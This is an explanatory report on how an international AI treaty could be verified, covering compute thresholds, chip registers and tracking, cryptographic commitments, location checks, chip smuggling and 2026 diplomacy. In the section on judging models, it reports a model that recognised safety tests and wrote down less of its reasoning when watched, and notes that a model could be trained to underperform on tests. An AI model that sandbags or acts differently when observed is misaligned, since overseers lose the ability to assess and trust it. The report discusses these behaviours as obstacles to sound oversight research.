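# Verification tools for an AI treaty: compute monitoring, zero-knowledge proofs and shutdown by consent of several states

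## What an AI treaty would have to check

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, for instance by capping the size of the systems that their companies may build. No such treaty exists, but researchers have spent several years studying how each party could find out whether the others were keeping their promises. Whether a treaty could last would depend on this work, which arms controllers call verification. Verification for nuclear weapons relies on inspectors, satellites, seals and cameras, while many of the tools proposed for AI are cryptographic and would sit inside or next to the computers that run AI systems.

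A developer produces an AI model in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of processors adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both run on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that perform many calculations in parallel and that companies install by the thousand in data centres. The treaty's checks would not cover ordinary phones and laptops.

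### Why promises are too little and open doors too much

A state that signed would have a strong reason to cheat, because secretly continuing while its rivals slowed down would give it a commercial lead and perhaps a military one. Outsiders would also struggle to catch it. Seismographs on other continents can detect a nuclear test, but a training run produces no such signal, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving customers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the problem to arms control, where the relevant information is incomplete, sensitive and sometimes deliberately obscured.

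No government with a serious AI industry is likely to let foreign inspectors check compliance by examining its systems directly. Anyone who copies the weights of a leading model has the model without having paid for the training run. The code contains the methods that set a company apart from its competitors. The same machines process customers' private data, and some may be doing military work. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board paper by independent scientists, calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. It describes the tradeoff as most acute where basic information, such as a data centre's location or capacity, reveals something of strategic value.

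In terms borrowed from cryptography, the prover is the state whose compliance is in question, together with its companies. The verifier is the state or international body that checks their compliance. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both prover and verifier. Harack points out that the verifier also has secrets. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass.

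### Why the proposals watch chips

Ideally an inspector would examine the model itself to establish what it can do, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that present techniques for reading the inner workings of the most capable models do not let an outsider reliably verify them. The board considers computing hardware one of the most promising alternatives, largely because it is physical. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, and a seller can refuse to deliver them. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. There are also few manufacturers, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

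Developers need a great many chips for a large training run. The size of a run is usually measured in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these per second at its peak, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips, which require a large building and a large electricity supply.

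These advantages could shrink. TSMC may not keep its present position in the market, since American export controls give China a reason to change it. President Trump acknowledged this in November 2026, telling reporters that China makes chips too and would supply itself if American firms stopped selling, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Monitoring data centres also misses much of what worries governments. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

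### Four questions for any scheme

Suppose a state declares 200,000 AI chips at four sites and promises not to use any of them in a training run above an agreed size, the treaty's compute threshold. Checking that promise requires answering four questions.

Inspectors would have to check whether the state has declared all its chips. If it keeps another 30,000 in an unreported building, even perfect records from the four declared sites will not reveal the violation. By the arithmetic above, the hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 100 days.

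A treaty would have to check what the known chips are doing. Counting them cannot establish this, because training and inference use the same hardware. The UN board discusses instruments outside the chip: power meters that detect tampering, and monitors on the links between machines. Together these could record energy use and communication patterns over time, but they could not show what the chips were computing.

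The verifier must be able to check the answer without learning the prover's secrets. A complete log of a training run would include the code, data and weights, but a summary that left them out could be made up. Harack proposes a family of techniques in which one party runs agreed code on its own private data and the other sees only the result, yet can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this with private data from more than one organisation. However, they were cooperating, and rival governments would put far more strain on the method. Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical way to do the same thing. They show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else.

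A verifier who detects a forbidden run in its third week can protest or impose sanctions, but the run continues in the meantime. It could be halted if the chips were built to stop working on command, or whenever their permission was not renewed. But the power to switch off another country's data centres could also be used as a weapon, so some designers would have the chips accept a command only if several named states had signed it, which is known as a k-of-n rule.

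### Planning for two hostile states

How reliable the checks must be depends on who is trying to defeat them. A company that wants to reassure its customers needs only modest protection. In the hardest case in the treaty literature, the prover and verifier are hostile states with first-rate cyber forces, and each expects the other to cheat and to spy where it can. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that their conclusions do not depend on goodwill.

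If the data centre stands on the prover's territory, the prover controls the building and can try to open any device the verifier installs there, so the device has to show signs of tampering. The prover, in turn, has to suspect that a foreign device is spying on it or contains a hidden off switch. The UN board wants several states to jointly audit the hardware and software for secret back doors, and wants better supply chain security so that nobody can divert or alter chips before they reach their enclosure.

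A third country may also be involved, because the state where a data centre stands (the host state) need not be the prover. The UN board warns that developers can rent capacity abroad to escape checks that depend on where chips are. If a company from one country trains a model on rented chips in another, its home state is the prover, but the host state controls access to the data centre and its power supply, so inspectors need the host state's permission to enter.

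Existing products do not meet the requirements of the hostile case. The closest is confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data from outsiders, including the machine's operator, while the chip works on it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it, and the UN board shares this doubt. Experts disagree widely about whether better hardware could satisfy rival states. The estimates the board reports range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to outright impossibility. Harack and colleagues are closer to the optimists, though one of their schemes would still require states to install new single-purpose hardware in data centres and build a separate, mutually verified data centre for the sensitive checks.

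### Commitments and signatures

Two pieces of ordinary cryptography recur throughout the proposed tools. Both are mature, and web browsers and banks rely on them every day.

A hash function turns any file, from a single word to the full record of a training run, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same string. Even a small change to the input gives an unrelated string, so "hello" produces one beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" produces one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same string, or to work out an input from its string unless the input is short or predictable enough to guess.

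This makes a hash useful as a commitment, which fixes data now so that someone can check it later. Suppose a prover runs a job on 4,096 chips in March and does not want to disclose the details. It hashes the record of the job and gives the verifier only the resulting string. In June the verifier selects that job for inspection, the prover produces the record, and a computer that both sides trust hashes it again. If the prover has changed 4,096 to 1,024, the strings will not match. Short secrets need an extra precaution, because a verifier who knew that the record was just a number between 1 and 100,000 could hash every possibility and look for the matching string. The prover therefore attaches a long random number to the record before hashing it and reveals that number only at the inspection.

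A commitment ties the prover to its claim but does not show that the claim is true, because a prover can fingerprint a false record as easily as an accurate one. In Harack's design, the hardware that runs the computation therefore generates the commitments itself, in a way the verifier has reason to trust. The prover later brings the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there compare the data with the commitments, run the agreed checks and release only the result.

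A digital signature shows who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to 5 on the way, the recipient would still have got 4 and known that something was wrong.

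With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the private key, 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor with today's computers. The signer also signs a hash of the message instead of the message itself.

Under a treaty, a chip might sign a statement about the software it is running (an attestation), and governments might sign an order to stop a data centre. In either case, a valid signature proves only that someone used the private key. A state that extracted a chip's key could forge any attestation from that chip.

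### The politics in late 2026

Governments have begun to talk about restraint but have not accepted any duty to prove it. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter that called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were unsure that the benefits of pacing outweighed its costs, but they wanted the United States to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other, so that pacing would be an option. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The text, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, includes assessments by an independent external auditor. This is the closest any of the year's documents comes to verification, but it falls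 far short. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, found nothing in it that legally compels the signers to change their behaviour. The quoted text also gives foreign governments no right to check compliance.

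Washington and Beijing agreed in May to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and established it during Xi Jinping's state visit in September. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same. Neither passage obliges anyone to declare chips, admit inspectors or hand over evidence. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported no details of what they would contain or how they would apply. Another meeting was due in December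 at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The most specific commitment from Shenzhen was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Where the commitment touches weapons, it falls in the area where Harack and colleagues expect verification to be hardest.

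## Writing a rule that can be checked

The Shenzhen commitment on military decisions contains nothing an inspector could measure. An AI treaty would need rules whose violation leaves evidence. The choice of rule would determine how many chips inspectors have to find, how closely they have to monitor them and how much they learn about the work done on them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power and its allocation among the things that states can verify now or could verify soon, and most proposals regulate one of these two. Some would ban training runs above a compute threshold, or require states to declare them. Others would cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A few would restrict which models may run, and for what purpose.

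### One site in numbers

A site with 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second (about 40% of an H100's peak), would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in total. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same division gives the other times in the table.

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
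| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |

If a treaty banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could ignore a site with 1,000 chips, because it would need eight years to break the rule. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could break the rule in a month, so inspectors would have to watch it.

The chips at the large site perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours even if they only answer customers' questions, so a high total does not prove a violation. Inspectors have to know how much computation went into each model. Someone who secretly used 1% of the chips for training would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, but would need about 8% of them to reach 10²⁶ within a year. Inspectors would therefore need records of chip use accurate to better than 1% to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but could tolerate an error of a few per cent if the limit were 10²⁶.

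### A ban above a threshold

One detailed draft of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site.

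Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training computation instead, because it is relatively easy to define and measure. Nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and the group thinks a limit set too high could do enormous harm. They therefore put theirs slightly below the models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and the margin allows for some improvement in them.

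By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, and no treaty could recall them, so the cap on post-training is meant to stop people from substantially modifying them. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The draft's precedent for setting limits below what the parties already possess is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

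These numbers follow from MIRI's view of the danger. A government that thinks extinction is unlikely has little reason to accept a limit that dozens of models already exceed. MIRI concedes in the draft that the political will does not exist. A limit of 10²⁶ would be easier to accept and much easier to check, but it would permit training runs a hundred times larger than MIRI considers prudent.

To prove a breach, inspectors would have to show that more than the permitted FLOP went into one model. This could be the least intrusive check, because in principle inspectors need only that total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, suggests that hardware could verifiably report how much computation a job used while keeping other details private. It also discusses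 possible attacks and open research questions.

A treaty would also have to define how to count operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in counting create loopholes in laws that rely on thresholds. Number formats are one example, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the count by changing the format. MIRI expects 16 H100s to reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, rather than the 18 days given in the table, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their peak speed.

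### A duty to declare large runs

Under a plain duty to declare, a developer may train a model of any size but must report the run first. Inspectors would not have to show that an unreported run was dangerous, or even what it was for. Suppose the 100,000-chip site declares a single run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for June, which would occupy it for about two weeks, and says it will serve customers for the rest of the month. If inspectors find that another 2,000 chips spent all June training a different model, they have found an undeclared run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

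A declaration could list only the site, the dates, the size of the run and a commitment to its full record. MIRI asks for far more when a run uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The state would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data, but they could not take any data away. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques from an agreed list.

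An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict. If the international agency did not answer within 30 days, its silence counted as approval, although it could extend the deadline. The newer draft's commentary still describes the band as requiring "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article it explains. The difference matters greatly to governments because a duty to report leaves the decision with the developer, while the newer text would let an American inspector block a Chinese company's project, or a Chinese inspector block an American company's, by withholding a signature.

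A duty to declare does not slow anyone down, but states could accept it before they agree on any limit. The MIRI researchers themselves envisage a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A cap on capabilities research

Companies improve their algorithms through many smaller experiments. A cap on the share of computing used for this work would limit it, which neither a ban nor a declaration does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could show that it was keeping to such a cap.

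The company would first log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any jobs they started. For inference, it would also include the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output fed into training. The company would keep the transcript too, unless it had agreed not to retain the customer's data.

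The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In one example, capabilities research uses 64% of the computing and serving customers uses 19%. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into capabilities, for instance because the company trains on the answers. The rest goes to classifiers that look for misuse (4%), other research (4%) and idle machines (7%). In another example, of a company under a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% and serving customers uses 51%.

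The company would publish these shares about every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest first including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting.

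They do not think this baseline is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to evade it. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without their knowledge. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most are that companies could use outside computing and misclassify capabilities work, both of which can happen without explicit deception. They admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work, so a manager who wants a project to continue will often find an argument for classifying it as something else.

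They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure. They estimated this for a proposed system in which auditors check companies, a milder setting than two hostile states. How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of all computing, it amounts to 6,000 chips at the example site. A company with a cap of 20% might be using 26%, which would weaken the slowdown without defeating it. But 6,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days, so the same audit could not enforce MIRI's ban.

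Requiring companies to publish their safety research is one way to avoid having to distinguish it from capabilities work. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes that companies spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors. Because work for customers could also feed the companies' research, they would have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The paper also calls for auditors to have extensive access, "acting like privileged internal employees". An American company might accept that from an American auditor, but between rival states it would amount to opening a state's research programme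 to its rival.

A cap set as a share of computing can also permit more than its percentage suggests. A fifth of the example site is 20,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. If the company doubled the site, it could do the same run in half the time without breaking the cap. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, instead recommends a hard cap on the total computing used for internal research, which would not grow with the company. Even large cuts may slow progress less than governments expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing that the previous step took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) points out.

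### Rules about which models may run

A treaty could also restrict how people use finished models instead of restricting training. AI Futures Project suggests that companies should be allowed to use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. The delay would have little effect if AI contributes little to research and a large effect if AI is accelerating it, so the group hopes that sceptics of rapid self-improvement could also support the rule.

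To find a breach, inspectors would need to know which model was running and what it was doing. They could check which model it was by comparing a hash of its weights with a register of older models. To check what it was doing, auditors would have to read its work and decide whether it amounts to AI research, which the proposal describes as feasible "with some iteration". Having to read the work makes this rule the most intrusive of the four, particularly if auditors must also decide whether the work is exempt as safety research.

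The United States applied such controls at home in 2026 without writing down a rule. The White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently in part because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objected that the government had no specific legal authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* recounts that the government then told OpenAI in June to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while officials approved early customers one by one. A government can improvise like this with companies that depend on its goodwill, but another state could not verify the result, because without a stated criterion nobody can say what would count as a breach.

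### What wears a threshold down

A compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more developers can then afford to train a model of a given performance, while developers with large budgets can reach a higher one. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years and less than 10²² in four and a half. It would then fall below MIRI's lower threshold, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in under three weeks without telling anyone. A single invention can also reduce the necessary computation suddenly. The same draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor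 of about seven.

The treaty's agency could lower the threshold each year to keep pace. The smallest site that inspectors have to watch would then shrink at the same rate, from 1,000 chips to about 12 in four years, and small sites are harder to find. Eventually the rule would reach consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. They therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people are doing. The restrictions would keep the rule workable for longer, but they would mean banning ideas, which leave much less physical evidence than data centres do.

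Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips, each small enough to remain undeclared under MIRI's draft, have slightly more capacity than the 1,000-chip site in the table. If they could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. In practice they would take longer, because the groups have to exchange updates to the model and slow connections leave chips waiting. Training methods that exchange updates less often reduce this delay. MIRI's draft makes the scheme illegal by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast connections or work on a job together. Enforcing that rule would still require a way to detect that separate groups are working together.

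A treaty could count FLOP per model instead of per site. Inspectors would then have to match records from different sites and trace the movement of weights between them, sometimes across borders and with the consent of more than one host state. They would also have to keep the count over time. MIRI's text limits each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP, and a final treaty would need to specify whether the FLOP from successive runs on the same model are added together.

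Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate training from inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more computation than the adjustments. If a developer uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP on the attempts and 2 × 10²³ on the adjustments, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is above MIRI's limit. A rule that counted only the adjustments would put the run far below the limit. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the attempts count.

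Answers that a model generates for training should count toward the threshold, or developers could move much of their training outside the rule. But inspectors would then have to establish which answers a company later used for training, including answers that another company generated for it. A meter on the chips cannot show how answers were used. Dean and Larsen's log has an entry for this, but enforcing a simple threshold would then require the detailed records that make a cap on research intrusive.

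### Judging the models instead

These problems all arise because computation is only a proxy for capability, so a treaty might limit capability directly. AI Futures Project proposes that governments measure capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and use the results to adjust the compute shares in its plan. If a capability test were the only limit, however, it might be too late. Inspectors can stop a training run at a given number of FLOP, but they can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may already have copied the weights.

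Test results may also mislead. A company could train its model to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and using AI to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance, but both checks require deep access to the company. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe.

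Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defended combining compute thresholds with tests after California's governor had questioned the use of such thresholds in regulation. A threshold would first pick out the largest models, which would then be tested to see whether they were dangerous. This spares small developers the cost of testing, but the threshold would have to be lowered as algorithms improved, or dangerous models would go untested.

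## Finding and counting the AI chips

A limit on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Inspectors would have to find these chips, which companies and governments have already bought, and follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. Following new chips is mostly record-keeping at a small number of factories, but inspectors would have to search for the existing ones, which some owners may be hiding.

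### Following new chips from the factory

Few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC also dominates packaging, the last major step, in which a factory joins the processor and memory into one unit.

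Inspectors could count at each of these steps. The notes to the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest starting with memory, processors, packaging, testing and server assembly, and also tracking the lithography machines. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. That process also makes phone chips, but inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

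Counting at several steps of production makes it harder to hide chips. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers ship 6 million stacks to the packaging plants in a year. If the plants report 950,000 finished chips, that accounts for 5.7 million stacks. The other 300,000 would be enough for 50,000 chips, so inspectors would look for them in the plants' stores and scrap. To conceal the chips, a packaging plant would also need its memory suppliers, often in another country, to falsify their records.

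Scher and colleagues would treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Treaty members could normally sell chips to each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of equipment. A factory can keep producing AI chips for much longer than the few years that each chip is useful, and a state could build up its industry under the treaty and then withdraw. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

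No international body counts chips in this way today, and doing so would be politically difficult in Taiwan and China. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The draft uses Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China also makes AI chips, so inspectors would need the same access to its factories as to Taiwan's.

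### Registers and random checks

Once a chip leaves the factory, inspectors need a record of where it goes. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each state would give the treaty's technical body a register of its AI chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and how they are connected. A state would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that a state could not report working chips as scrap.

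Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a state has registered 200,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 0.5% chance of being missing. If they pick 600, the probability that all 600 are in place is 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of discovering the diversion. For the same chance of discovery, they would need to pick at most 20 chips if the state had moved 30,000, and about 6,000 if it had moved 100.

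The calculation assumes that the register is complete, because a chip that was never registered cannot be found missing. The register should therefore start from the factories' records rather than from what each state chooses to declare.

Inspectors also have to be sure that they are looking at a real chip. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a case that American prosecutors brought in 2026, in which the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to remove the stickers from genuine Nvidia products and put them on dummy servers. The real servers had gone to China. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes another case, in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. Inspectors would therefore have to make each sampled chip prove its identity by signing a random number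 with its private key, and come back at unpredictable times.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

CNAS, a Washington think tank, also describes a way to check on chips between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip is. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

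A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The weak point is the chip's private key. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location.

The method suits export controls better than a treaty. An American official may only need to know that a chip is not in China, but a treaty inspector would need to know that a chip in China is at a declared site and not in an unreported building 300 km away. Locating the chip to within a radius of 600 km cannot show that. A chip with no outside connection cannot reply, so a treaty would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that location does not reveal the user, since a chip in Singapore might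 serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He also argues that owners could route the signals through other networks. That would defeat a system that relies on internet addresses, but a detour only adds to the delay that a timed check measures.

Developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Since December 2025, Nvidia has also sold Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their own chips. The company confirmed that the software can show which country a chip is in, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

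The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips subject to export controls. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package.

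### Evidence from smuggling

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, which would be about 10% of the country's training capacity. Scher and colleagues think the total smuggled by late 2025 was between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a wide range because so little is known about where the chips went.

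Individual shipments can be large enough to matter under a strict treaty. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, which would make 1,040 chips, each considerably faster than an H100. Together they would supply more computing power than the 1,000-chip site that can reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that American prosecutors accuse a California man of buying 27 H100 servers in a single order. At eight chips each, they would hold 216, more than thirteen times the number MIRI's draft would allow outside a declared site.

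Some of these schemes left signs that a better system might have caught. In the hair-dryer case, a Bangkok company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers but lacked the 100 megawatts (MW) of data centre space needed to run them. American officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed, according to Engadget. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country were no reason for suspicion. A treaty could settle such arguments in advance by requiring buyers to show, before delivery, that they have the electricity to run the chips.

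Investigations are also slow compared with training runs. The US Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, in 2024, but its agents did not check the company's site until June 2025. The government still announced no charges in its November 2026 statement on the criminal inquiry, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

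Under export controls, US Commerce Department officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. They rely on exporters to check buyers against the department's list of banned companies, which a smuggler can avoid by setting up a new company in a few days. A treaty could improve on this with a register that starts at the factory and makes each owner answer for each chip. However, the treaty's inspectors might face a government that helps smugglers, whereas American investigators mostly chase private ones.

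### Gathering the chips at declared sites

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues would also require states to bring their chips together at declared sites, which would have to hold every group larger than 16 H100s. Inspectors could then count the chips and monitor their use. Inspectors might, for example, have to be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state had too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could order it to merge some.

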